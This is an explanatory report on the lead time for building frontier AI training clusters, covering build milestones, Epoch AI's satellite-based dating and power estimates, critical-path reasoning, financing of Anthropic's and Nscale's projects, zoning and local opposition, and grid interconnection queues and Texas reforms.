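# How long it takes to build a frontier AI training cluster, from investment decision to first training run

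## What is timed, and why published build times differ

A frontier AI training cluster is a very large group of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they work as a single machine. Companies use it to train their most capable models. The chips sit in racks inside data halls, on a campus with a substation, a cooling plant and sometimes its own power station. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion, covers 875 acres, and needs about as much electricity as the city of Seattle.

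The size that counts as "frontier" keeps rising. In September 2024 the largest known AI data center was Colossus 1 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In late November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with computing capacity equivalent to nearly 1.5 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Build time therefore matters a good deal, because a cluster that would have been the world's largest when its owner approved it can be middling by the time it runs.

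Lead time is the time from the decision to fund a cluster until the cluster can run a training job at its planned scale. A project passes eight milestones on the way, in roughly this order:

1. Funding commitment: the company and its lenders commit the money. Lead time starts here.
2. Control of a site: the company, or a developer acting for it, buys or leases land or an existing building.
3. Power agreement: a utility agrees to connect the site to the grid, or a supplier agrees to generate power there.
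4. Start of construction: crews clear the land.
5. Energization: the site, or one building on it, first receives usable electricity.
6. First racks: workers install the first cabinets of servers.
7. First operational building: one building has power, cooling and working computers.
8. Full capacity: all the planned chips run and can work on one training job. Lead time ends here.

The order of these steps can vary. A developer may buy land and apply for power long before any AI company wants a cluster there. The AI company that later signs for the site benefits from that earlier work, so its own lead time is shorter than the total time since the developer began.

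Many published figures start from a press release, which is not on the list. Developers and landowners often announce projects with no financing, no equipment orders and no study by the utility of whether it can connect them, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Such a project has barely begun when it is announced, whereas another company may announce its site when the steel is already up.

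### Different clocks

Published build times for the same campus can differ because they are measured to different milestones. Amazon's Project Rainier, near New Carlisle in Indiana, runs models for the AI company Anthropic. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), construction began in September 2024, seven of the 30 planned buildings were running within seven months, and the campus "became fully operational" in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that the power available to computers there will nearly double, from 1,037 megawatts (MW) to 1,925 MW, by the first quarter of 2028. The build therefore took seven months to the first batch of buildings and thirteen months to the date Amazon chose as completion, and the whole plan is projected to take about three and a half years. All three figures leave out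 the time before construction began.

The most quoted short and long build times start and end at different events. Fortune (2024) reported Musk's statement that xAI had brought Colossus 1 online in 122 days "from start to finish", but Musk did not say which event was the start. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that getting from land purchase to a delivered data center can take more than four years. The two figures can both be true, because the first is a single company's record and the second is how long a slow project can take when it begins with bare land.

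Economists at the US Federal Reserve handle the problem better by timing planning and construction separately. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses US construction records from 2003 to September 2025. For data centers worth more than $250 million, planning took 15 months on average (median 9) and construction took 20 (median 18). The gap between average and median is wider for planning because a minority of very slow projects pulls the average up. One large project in ten waited 37 months or more before breaking ground, and about 30 percent of the large projects never broke ground.

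These averages are a weak guide to frontier clusters. The median project in the group cost under half a billion dollars, while a gigawatt campus costs around $30 billion. The construction figure comes from only 48 completed projects, so it excludes large sites still under construction in 2025. Still, if planning takes roughly two fifths of the total, a build time measured from the start of construction omits a large part of the lead time.

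### Units of power and compute

Companies usually state the size of a site in watts, which can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electricity available to servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, including cooling and losses. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power. When there is no better evidence, its *Methodology* uses a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers for themselves and their cloud customers) and 1.4 for everyone else.

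The difference between IT power and facility power is large enough to change the date of a milestone. When two buildings at Abilene were in operation, Epoch AI credited the campus with 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. By late November 2026, its IT power had grown to 824 MW. At the same ratio, its facility power would be about 1,150 MW, so Abilene had passed one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of facility power but was well short of one gigawatt of IT power. Anyone who writes that a site "reached a gigawatt" in a given month needs to say which of the two they mean.

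Watts also do not show how much computing a site can do, since newer chips do more with the same electricity. For that Epoch uses H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's capacity:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

A site's H100-equivalents are its peak speed divided by that of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. The two Abilene buildings had a combined peak of 5.04 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Sites can rank differently by compute than by power. In November 2026, New Carlisle had more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less compute (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000).

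Epoch often does not know which chips a site holds, so for these compute figures it infers the type from what the owner was acquiring at the time and calculates the number from the site's IT power. More importantly for training, Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A campus with a million H100-equivalents may therefore hold several separate clusters, or use much of its capacity to serve users.

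### How Epoch AI dates a site

Much of the public evidence on build times comes from Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to look for three dates at each site. It counts construction as started when images or local permits show that crews are clearing land or building. It counts a site as first operational when there is evidence of a live electrical load, or when a finished building has its cooling and power equipment in place. The third date is when facility power reaches one gigawatt, though the project may continue after that.

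Satellite images don't show the racks inside a building, so estimates of the operational date usually rely on a rule of thumb. Epoch assumes 150 days between a finished roof and operation, to allow for fit-out (installing power, cooling and racks in the empty building) and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch postpones the date until the equipment appears.

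That exception applies at Google's Omaha site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the start of land clearing to November 2021 and the first working building to April 2024, six months after its roof was complete. The second building started up in November 2024, eight months after its roof was complete, because the cooling towers were only then finished. Epoch did not record that it was confident of this until April 2025. The delay can be longer when the developer is new to the work. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the shell of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius went up remarkably fast, but the mechanical and electrical equipment took far longer. Almost three months after an executive had promised imminent delivery of the whole 50 MW building, the chillers for half of it were still not in place.

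To work out when a site reached a gigawatt, Epoch also has to estimate its power from overhead images. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves as heat, so the size and number of chillers and cooling towers indicate roughly how much computing a building can support. Epoch multiplies the capacity of one cooling unit by the number of units, divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power, and then uses the ratio to convert IT power to facility power.

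Four in five of Epoch AI's estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. For a campus that adds buildings over a year or two, an error of that size could shift the estimated date of reaching one gigawatt by months. A cooling unit's true capacity could in principle be twice the estimate or half of it, but Epoch reports near-perfect estimates in the two cases where it learned the real cooling capacity, and estimates between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value where it had some other figure to compare. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch tuned it on the same reference data.

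Epoch also at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and so estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building that could not plausibly use that much. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling equipment outside, so Epoch has to estimate New Carlisle's power from filings, chip efficiency and other people's reporting.

The dates are approximate and can err in either direction. Free low-resolution images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but sharp ones are sporadic, so a site first seen above one gigawatt may already be at 1.2 or 1.5. Some companies use "operational" for the day a site draws power, and others for the day a cluster comes online. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images for Colossus and for a data center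 in the United Arab Emirates, and finds enough inconsistency to warn against relying on official timelines or permits alone. Images are good evidence that a building exists, but they cannot confirm that the chips inside have run a training job together, which is where lead time ends.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 4, 2025) used this method to produce the most useful range so far for very large sites. It projected 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power. Epoch expected the first sites to reach one gigawatt in 2026: New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's Fayetteville site in March, Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. The one-year figure was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2. Not every forecast held. In late November 2026, Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power, or roughly 880 MW of facility power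 at a typical facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3.

Even a perfectly accurate forecast of this kind would not give the full lead time, because it starts after the company has found money, land and usually a source of power. It also ends when the site reaches a round-number size, which may be most of one campus but only half of another.

### The critical path

The finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Adding up the length of every step overstates the build time, because many steps run at the same time. Shortening a step outside the critical path does not bring the finish date forward.

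Suppose a company needs 6 months after its funding decision to secure a site. It then arranges power, prepares a building and orders chips, all in parallel. When all three are ready, it spends 3 months on installation and testing. The table gives made-up durations for three versions of this project.

| Illustrative durations, in months | Grid power, new building | On-site power, new building | On-site power, converted building |
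|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the site | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Power | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Building | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Chips | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Installation and testing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lead time | 33 | 23 | 19 |

With grid power, the lead time is 6 + 24 + 3 = 33 months, and the building is ready ten months before it has electricity. Generating power on site shortens the wait for power by 14 months but the lead time by only 10, because the company then has to wait for the building. If the company also converts an existing building in 5 months, the lead time falls to 19 months and again depends on when power is available. With grid power, the same conversion would save no time, because the company would still be waiting for electricity.

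Even immediate chip delivery would not shorten any of the three projects, which would still take 33, 23 and 19 months. Slower delivery would delay the quickest project first. If delivery takes 11 months instead of 9, both projects with a new building still finish on time, but the 19-month project, which uses a converted building, finishes a month late.

The timing of chip orders also makes the critical path hard to identify from outside. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of IT power, so companies don't want to store them for fifteen months. A company waiting for a grid connection will order its chips late, so that they arrive shortly before the power does. Someone watching the site then sees racks and power arrive in the same month and can't tell which one the company had been waiting for.

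## Financing, land and local approval

When Amazon builds a campus with its own cash, the lead time starts the day it decides to fund the project. But an AI lab that rents its computers depends on several companies, which commit their money on different dates.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing, when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the buildout is financed. A special-purpose company called AI XPV Platform has $34.5 billion of debt commitments from investors, which it uses to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. At each of five sites, a separate project company borrows money, builds the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

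Broadcom and Google, which both profit from TPU sales, reduce the lenders' risk. Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic defaults, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

### The order of commitments

An "investment decision" of this kind consists of at least five commitments.

| Commitment | What it means | What usually comes first |
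|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Tenant and developer set out the terms they hope to agree | A site with a plausible source of power |
| Lease or computing contract | The tenant promises years of payments once capacity is ready | Agreement on price, size and delivery date |
| Equipment deposits | The developer pays to hold a place in manufacturers' queues | Cash of its own, or a loan |
| Loan closing | Lenders commit the money for construction | A signed lease |
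| Chip order | The chips' owner commits to buying servers | A signed customer and, often, a separate chip loan |

A letter of intent often isn't binding. In March 2026, Nscale, a London cloud company, announced that Microsoft had signed one for up to 1.35 GW of Nvidia chips at a planned campus in West Virginia (Nscale, 2026). Anthropic made a firmer commitment in August, when it agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on capacity there, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026).

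The lease normally has to be signed before the construction loan, because the rent repays the loan. Fluidstack starts paying only as each building is delivered, so lenders also want someone to promise that the buildings will be finished. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf made that promise.

Across the five sites, the project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of IT power before construction began, or roughly $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's general estimate is that a gigawatt campus costs about $12 billion excluding servers and network equipment, so loans of this size pay for most of the construction. Until its loan closes, a small developer can afford little beyond the land, the design work and some deposits.

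Chip loans can close later, and lenders pay them out gradually. AI XPV Platform expects to draw its loan in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Nscale has a smaller loan of the same type, a "delayed-draw" loan secured on the chips it pays for (Pratty, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Nscale secures $1.4bn chip loan*). Nscale said the money was for clusters whose customers had already signed contracts, with some left over for clusters still in preparation.

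Manufacturers want deposits on equipment before lenders have paid out any money. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that hyperscalers now reserve transformers and switchgear while still working out a project's scope. Knuhtsen and colleagues also report hearing that buyers of on-site power systems routinely prepay 10 to 15 percent to hold a place in the queue.

A shortage of cash can delay a data center's opening if the developer has to wait for a loan before ordering equipment. Suppose a developer signs a lease in January, closes its loan in July, and needs switchgear that takes 14 months to arrive. If it can pay the deposit from its own cash in January, the switchgear arrives in March of the next year, rather than in September if it has to wait for the loan.

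### Joining a project that has already begun

A lab can skip much of the early work by renting from a developer that has already done it. Fidelis New Energy had been developing the West Virginia campus, according to The Information. In March 2026, before Anthropic signed, Nscale agreed to buy the company that held the site, including up to 2,250 acres and a state-certified microgrid, a local power system that can run separately from the public grid (Nscale, 2026).

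The first chips should come online from the end of 2027, according to Sina's *Anthropic拟向Nscale支付450亿美元租用AI算力* (2026). That would be about 16 months after Anthropic's agreement and 21 months after Nscale's. Both figures exclude Fidelis's earlier work and end when the first chips come online, well before full capacity.

According to Epoch AI's account of the Fluidstack sites, a tenant of a powered site gains a large electrical connection, finished interconnection work, permits, equipment and a construction pipeline, any of which could take a newcomer a long time to get. Anthropic and Fluidstack can also have the sites built in parallel by using several developers at once.

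Splitting the capacity across five sites is a drawback for training. The sites range from 168 to 430 MW of IT power, and the largest has less than a third of the total. A lab that wants a gigawatt at one site has far fewer half-finished projects to choose from.

### When the money comes late

Anthropic signed its West Virginia contract with Nscale before Nscale had secured the funds to build or equip the first building. *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale disclosed this in the filings for its planned stock-market listing, and that Anthropic can withdraw if the financing is not in place by a set deadline. Nscale needs the contract in order to borrow.

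EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the payments also depend on delivery and on the service being available, so a lender has to trust Nscale to finish the project before there is any income.

At the end of October, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee the value of the 460 MW building. If Nscale failed to make its construction payments, Nvidia would take over the site temporarily and help find a buyer and a new tenant. In mid-November, the $44.6 billion build still had no committed financing (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). About 13 of the 16 months between the contract and the first chips remained.

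The Financial Times cited this contract as an example in an October 2026 report on strain in the industry. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of that report, adds that Anthropic could also cancel if Nscale misses its delivery deadline. Shares in CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, had fallen 23.6 percent in a week, and some corporate bonds were trading at distressed prices. SB Energy and the Australian company Firmus had postponed or shelved their stock-market listings. According to the newspaper, AI companies rushing to secure computing capacity had turned to inexperienced suppliers without checking closely enough whether the projects were viable or could raise the money.

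Ten months earlier, by contrast, Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) described lenders eager to fund data centers and one borrower asking to borrow 150 percent of the construction cost.

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on building frontier clusters, since investors had lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's buildout, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. That is good evidence, but Google or Broadcom backed most of those loans. Investors lent $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's support, but they charged 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest supported portion, partly because they are also last in line for repayment. Epoch AI was also writing before the October fall in the market.

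Nscale's record suggests that the trouble is specific to certain projects. On August 31, the company closed two loans totaling about $3 billion, mainly for chips and networking at sites in Texas and North Carolina, and both received investment-grade ratings (Nscale, 2026). The West Virginia project needs many times as much, and the company lost about $1 billion in six months. Financing therefore seems to cause delays for young developers with very large contracts and no rich guarantor. For a hyperscaler, or a developer backed by one, it probably doesn't determine the opening date.

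Financing can also be late because of some other problem. *No power, no deal* (Russi, Quinn and Benson, 2026) reports that grid constraints threaten data center financings. If a lender refuses to close because the site has no firm date for electricity, a more willing lender wouldn't make the power arrive sooner.

### Finding and holding land

Developers consider power first when choosing a site, because it is the hardest thing to add later. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, which pushes developers toward remote places with spare transmission capacity or a large gas pipeline nearby. The plot has to fit the data halls, the substation, the cooling plant and perhaps a power station.

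Water supply matters if the cooling system evaporates water. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant and leases it back to the city for $10 a year. A cluster also needs fibre-optic lines, but one used for training can be more remote than one that answers users' questions, because no user is waiting for a reply.

Developers often delay buying the land. They can first pay the owner for an option, which is the right to buy at an agreed price before a certain date. If the county refuses permission or the utility can't supply enough power, the developer loses the option fee but isn't left owning several hundred acres of farmland.

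Large companies keep several such sites in reserve, a practice known as land banking. This costs money, since some of the sites will never hold a data center, but a company refused approval in one county doesn't have to start over. Land banking also makes a company's land purchases a poor guide to what it will build.

Another shortcut is to buy land where someone else has already obtained a grid connection, or soon will. The buyer pays extra because the seller has already spent years waiting for the connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues name Lancium and Cloverleaf among the companies that profit from selling or leasing this "powered land". The developer can finance the land separately from the buildings and chips. For example, Lancium closed $600 million of financing to support the first 1.2 GW at Abilene, according to Project Finance International's *DC deals go short*.

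Since so many announced projects amount to little more than a claim on some land, Knuhtsen and colleagues use a simple test of which ones are serious. A project usually leaves the high-risk stage when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of these:

- **Land:** a completed purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long ground lease or an exclusivity agreement.
- **Power:** a grid connection, or generators on order for the site.
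- **Permits:** construction approval and, where the site will burn gas, air permits.

The test is useful because outsiders can often check its criteria in public records. It doesn't include financing, though SemiAnalysis adds that ordering long-lead equipment is crucial and takes capital. The West Virginia campus has land and a certified plan for power, so it could do fairly well on the test even though its first building has no committed financing.

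### Rezoning and hearings

Much of the land that suits a gigawatt campus is farmland, where local rules don't allow a data center, so the developer has to apply for rezoning. In a typical US county, planning staff review the application, a planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected board holds another hearing and votes.

If the board approves the rezoning, the developer submits a site plan showing exactly where the buildings, roads, drainage and noise barriers will go. Officials can often approve this plan without another political vote. Building permits come next. Land already zoned for industry doesn't need rezoning, which is one reason old factory sites appeal to developers.

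Rezoning alone can take a year. Virginia, the largest data center market in the US, gives a county board up to 12 months to decide an application, and longer if the applicant agrees. The Federal Reserve economists' median planning time for a large project is 9 months, so many developers probably win approval faster or start with land that doesn't need rezoning. Developers can also do the engineering design and order equipment while the county deliberates, if they are willing to risk the money.

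CloudBurst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, shows how long approval can take for a newcomer. In February 2025, before it had many of the approvals it needed, it announced a 1.2 GW campus, with the first 50 MW to be running by the third quarter of 2026. It broke ground on that first phase in November 2025, and the county approved a project worth more than $10 billion in April 2026, 14 months after the announcement. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that construction of the shell had still not started.

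They use their figure of more than four years from land purchase to delivery to warn about announcements like this one. The figure is plausible for a slow project. If construction takes the average 20 months, four years leaves 28 months between buying the land and breaking ground, and the slowest tenth of large projects in the Federal Reserve data took longer than that to plan. The figure doesn't fit a company that converts an existing building or buys powered land, because that company has paid to avoid most of those 28 months.

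### Local opposition and moratoriums

By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 US states had filed bills for moratoriums, which temporarily freeze permits for new data centers, and at least four Indiana counties had enacted them. Residents object mainly to the data centers' demands on power, water and land. According to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, opposition delayed or cancelled $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026.

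The research firm STL Partners gives lower figures, about $77 billion of disrupted investment in the US and $42 billion in Europe, as reported in The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). Both sets of figures combine delays with cancellations, and the totals depend heavily on which announcements one believes. Still, Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists local opposition among the threats to even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies.

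Knuhtsen and colleagues think that the opposition mostly stops projects that would not have been built soon anyway. The four Indiana counties had no data centers, and SemiAnalysis knew of no projects there beyond the early stages. Maine came close to enacting the first statewide ban before its governor vetoed the bill, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there. Nearly all the proposals that counties rejected or developers withdrew had no equipment on order and no grid agreement. In the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of year-end North American capacity by only about 1 percent for hyperscalers' own buildings and by less than 5 percent for those that developers lease out.

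SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has an interest in defending it, but the argument is convincing for 2026 because a data center due to open that year needed its permits long before the moratoriums began. The argument is much weaker for later years. If a project can take four years from land purchase to delivery, a site that a county turns down in 2026 might have opened in 2029 or 2030, and a steady forecast for 2026 does not account for that loss.

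How much the loss of a site matters depends on how easily the company can build elsewhere. Experienced developers often withdraw a proposal before the formal vote, so that opponents in other counties can't cite a refusal. They then redesign the project or move it somewhere more likely to approve it. A company that already holds other sites may lose only a few months, while one with a single site has to start again.

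Opposition seldom stops a project that is funded and under way, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but it can slow each remaining approval. At Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico, state regulators received about 7,155 public comments on the air permits. They ordered a hearing and moved their target decision date from April to July 2026, also citing changes the applicant was about to make. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029 because of trouble over a gas pipeline. According to 정, Oracle warned its partners in September that power might arrive late but kept to its own schedule.

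## Connecting to the grid

A Stargate campus planned for Port Washington, a small city north of Milwaukee, will need about 1,300 MW in its first phase. We Energies, the local utility, supplies less than 100 MW to its largest current customer, according to *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin’s Costliest Ever* (Schulz, 2026). Few local networks can supply a customer as large as the campus without new high-voltage lines and substations. A new AI data center can be running in a year, but the infrastructure to power it could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*.

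Interconnection is the process in which a utility or grid operator studies, approves and builds a connection for a new large user. Most of the delay comes from the studies and the construction of lines, and most reforms speed up only the studies.

### From application to full power

A developer that wants one gigawatt for a new campus on farmland applies to the local utility, stating how much power it will need as each building opens, how quickly its demand can change and what backup generators it will have. It pays a fee or deposit and usually must show that it controls the land. If another company owns the high-voltage lines, the utility passes the request on to them. At Port Washington, for example, We Energies told American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the lines in eastern Wisconsin, that its own distribution system could not support the new load, according to the Public Service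 Commission of Wisconsin's *Ozaukee Co. Distribution Interconnection Project*.

The next step is the system impact study, which calculates how the extra gigawatt would affect the grid. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network as expected when the campus opens, including the customers ahead in the queue. They calculate how much current each line and transformer would carry at peak demand, and whether the voltage at each substation would stay within limits. They then repeat the calculation with each major line, transformer and power plant out of service in turn, because the grid has to keep running if any one of them fails.

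The grid must be able to meet demand even if a line fails, and this requirement takes up a lot of capacity. Suppose two lines feed an area and each can carry 1,200 MW. They can deliver 2,400 MW on a normal day, but only 1,200 MW if one fails. If the area already uses 500 MW, the utility can promise a 1,000 MW campus only 700 MW, and the remaining 300 MW has to wait for another line.

The engineers also check whether existing circuit breakers could interrupt a short circuit once the new equipment is in place. Finally, they simulate the seconds after a disturbance, which matters more for a data center than for most customers because a whole campus can drop off the grid at once. 404 Media reports that a data center disconnected from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states, and the power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago. At Port Washington, ATC plans to spend about $1.1 billion on a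 system at one substation to steady the grid against the campus's large and shifting demand.

The system impact study lists equipment that would be overloaded or inadequate. The facilities study turns the list into a design, with a cost and a construction schedule for each item. Engineers decide how many miles of line to build and which transformers to buy. They also plan when crews can switch off existing lines to work on them, which can be difficult. ATC, for example, had to add temporary bypass lines to its plans to avoid outages during construction.

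The developer then signs an agreement that sets the size of the supply, when it will increase, and the developer's share of the cost. The developer normally also posts financial security, so other customers don't have to pay for a substation nobody uses.

Construction can take longer than the studies. The utility needs a route, land rights and often a state regulator's approval, and large transformers and switchgear can take years to arrive. New transmission lines also attract opposition, often from people who live far from the data center. Fortune (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's consumer advocate is contesting a $1.7 billion line of more than 200 miles, partly because he doubts the data center demand will materialize. A coalition in Texas wants regulators to move another line to a slightly longer route along existing highways.

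Utilities rarely supply a gigawatt all at once. A utility might first supply 200 MW from spare capacity on an existing line, then add more as each new transformer and line enters service. A site can therefore get its first power a year or more before it has enough for the whole cluster.

### How one withdrawal affects the others

Each study assumes that every applicant ahead in the queue will connect. When one drops out, the results for the applicants behind it may no longer hold.

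Suppose an area has 1,500 MW of spare capacity, and a new line would add another 1,500 MW. Three developers apply in order.

| Applicant | Request | Original result | Result if A withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 MW | Fits on existing lines | Leaves the queue |
| B | 1,000 MW | Needs the new line | Fits on existing lines |
| C | 800 MW | Fits on the new line that B pays for | Needs the new line |

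After A withdraws, B no longer has to pay for a line or wait for one. But C was going to use B's line, and now has to pay for it and perhaps wait years longer. The engineers have to repeat both studies to find this out. If C also withdraws because the line is too expensive, they have to restudy whoever is behind C.

### Data centers and power plants wait in different queues

Many published waiting times are for power plants applying to supply electricity to the grid, and don't measure how long a data center waits. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's count of 8,200 generation and storage projects waiting to connect, and reports that only 13 percent of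 projects that applied between 2000 and 2020 have started operating.

Grid connection studies for power plants differ from those for data centers. A power plant adds electricity to the network, and the operator can often tell it to produce less when the lines are full. A data center with an ordinary connection draws power even in the hour of the year when the grid is most strained, so engineers have to make sure the lines can carry that power then. There also has to be enough generation to supply it, so a data center can get through the connection queue and still depend on power plants that are waiting to connect.

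Federal regulators have had standard procedures for connecting power plants since 2003, but have traditionally left the rules for large users to states and utilities. In California, for example, the companies that own the power lines handle requests from large users under their own rules (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). This makes it hard to compile a national waiting time for data centers, so the best evidence comes from individual utilities.

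### Waits by region

Northern Virginia has the most data centers in the world and some of the longest waits for grid connections. In 2022, its main utility, Dominion, found that it couldn't supply all the new data centers in part of Loudoun County. Data Center Dynamics reported that the bottleneck was a single 500-kilovolt line, which Dominion did not expect to finish until 2026. By 2024, Dominion was telling developers that a new site needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years. Knuhtsen and colleagues give seven years as the low end of their range for several metropolitan areas.

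Dominion's territory is part of PJM, but its wait is a poor guide to waits elsewhere on that grid. Wilson and Li write that PJM still has no specific rules for connecting large users, so the wait depends on the local utility and its spare capacity. A developer in rural Ohio may find a substation with room for several hundred megawatts, while a developer in Loudoun County may be waiting for the same new power line as its neighbors.

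Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, said in 2022 that it expected to connect no new data centers in Dublin until 2028. The Irish regulator reopened the connection process in December 2025, but only to data centers that provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand, so developers there can shorten the wait only by building that capacity too.

Texas attracted many developers because it had land, gas and a reputation for quick connections. But new applicants have had no firm connection date since August 2026, because the state has paused connecting new data centers while it works out which requests are real.

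### Speculative requests in Texas

ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, had more than 410 GW of connection requests from large users in April 2026. The total rose to 438 GW in June, almost 90 percent of it for data centers (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*), and to an estimated 474 GW by early August (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

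Demand on Texas's ERCOT grid reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies, up from the previous record of about 85 GW. The queue is more than five times the new record, and developers could not build all of it.

Most of this excess exists because a request costs little and a place near the front of the queue can be very valuable. A company that wants a single 1 GW campus may apply at five sites and build at whichever one gets power first. Its requests then add 5 GW to the queue, 4 GW of which the company will never use. Other applicants have no customer and hope to sell the site once it has a connection. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said speculation by developers had inflated queues across the country, and "especially in ERCOT". Vistra profits when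 investors expect high demand, so Burke had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Figures from Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, give some idea of how much of the queue is serious. At the end of September, it held 795 requests from large users, including 293 GW for data centers and 19 GW for industry. Its record peak demand is 33.3 GW. When ERCOT began sorting projects for its first group study, Oncor submitted 45 GW, about a seventh of what it held, and 10 GW of that was already receiving power.

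The size of a queue is therefore a poor guide to how long a project will wait in it. If six in seven requests are withdrawn, a real project may connect much sooner than it would if they all went ahead. But speculative requests still cause problems, because engineers have to study them and each withdrawal can change the study results for the projects behind it.

### Senate Bill 6 and batch studies

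Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to make speculative connection requests more expensive and easier to spot. An applicant for 75 MW or more must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that it controls the site, post financial security, and disclose any similar requests elsewhere in the state that could lead it to drop this one. Large users that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator, ERCOT, cut their demand or switch them to backup generators in an emergency.

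The study fee alone won't deter many developers, because it is tiny next to the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt campus, and the queue kept growing for more than a year after the law passed. Security that rises with the size of the request should work better, because a developer with five applications would have to tie up five times as much money. The disclosure rule also lets a utility avoid planning a new line for a project that will probably go elsewhere.

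The other main reform is to study projects in batches rather than one at a time. In June 2026, the Texas utility regulator approved the first round, called Batch Zero. Engineers model a group of requests together and look for the upgrades the whole group needs. In the example above, they would study A, B and C together and plan one line for all three. If A then withdrew, they would still have to revise the result, but they could do so once for everyone. The drawback is that a project ready early has to wait for the batch.

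Batch Zero also soon fell behind schedule. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and paused new connections until it was done. Developers that don't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on local communities could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

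Meanwhile, ERCOT provisionally classified 24 GW of Oncor's 45 GW as base load, which the study takes as given, and the other 21 GW as load it still has to study. Nexithon Technologies notes that a project keeps its classification only if the audit confirms the developer's statements about it.

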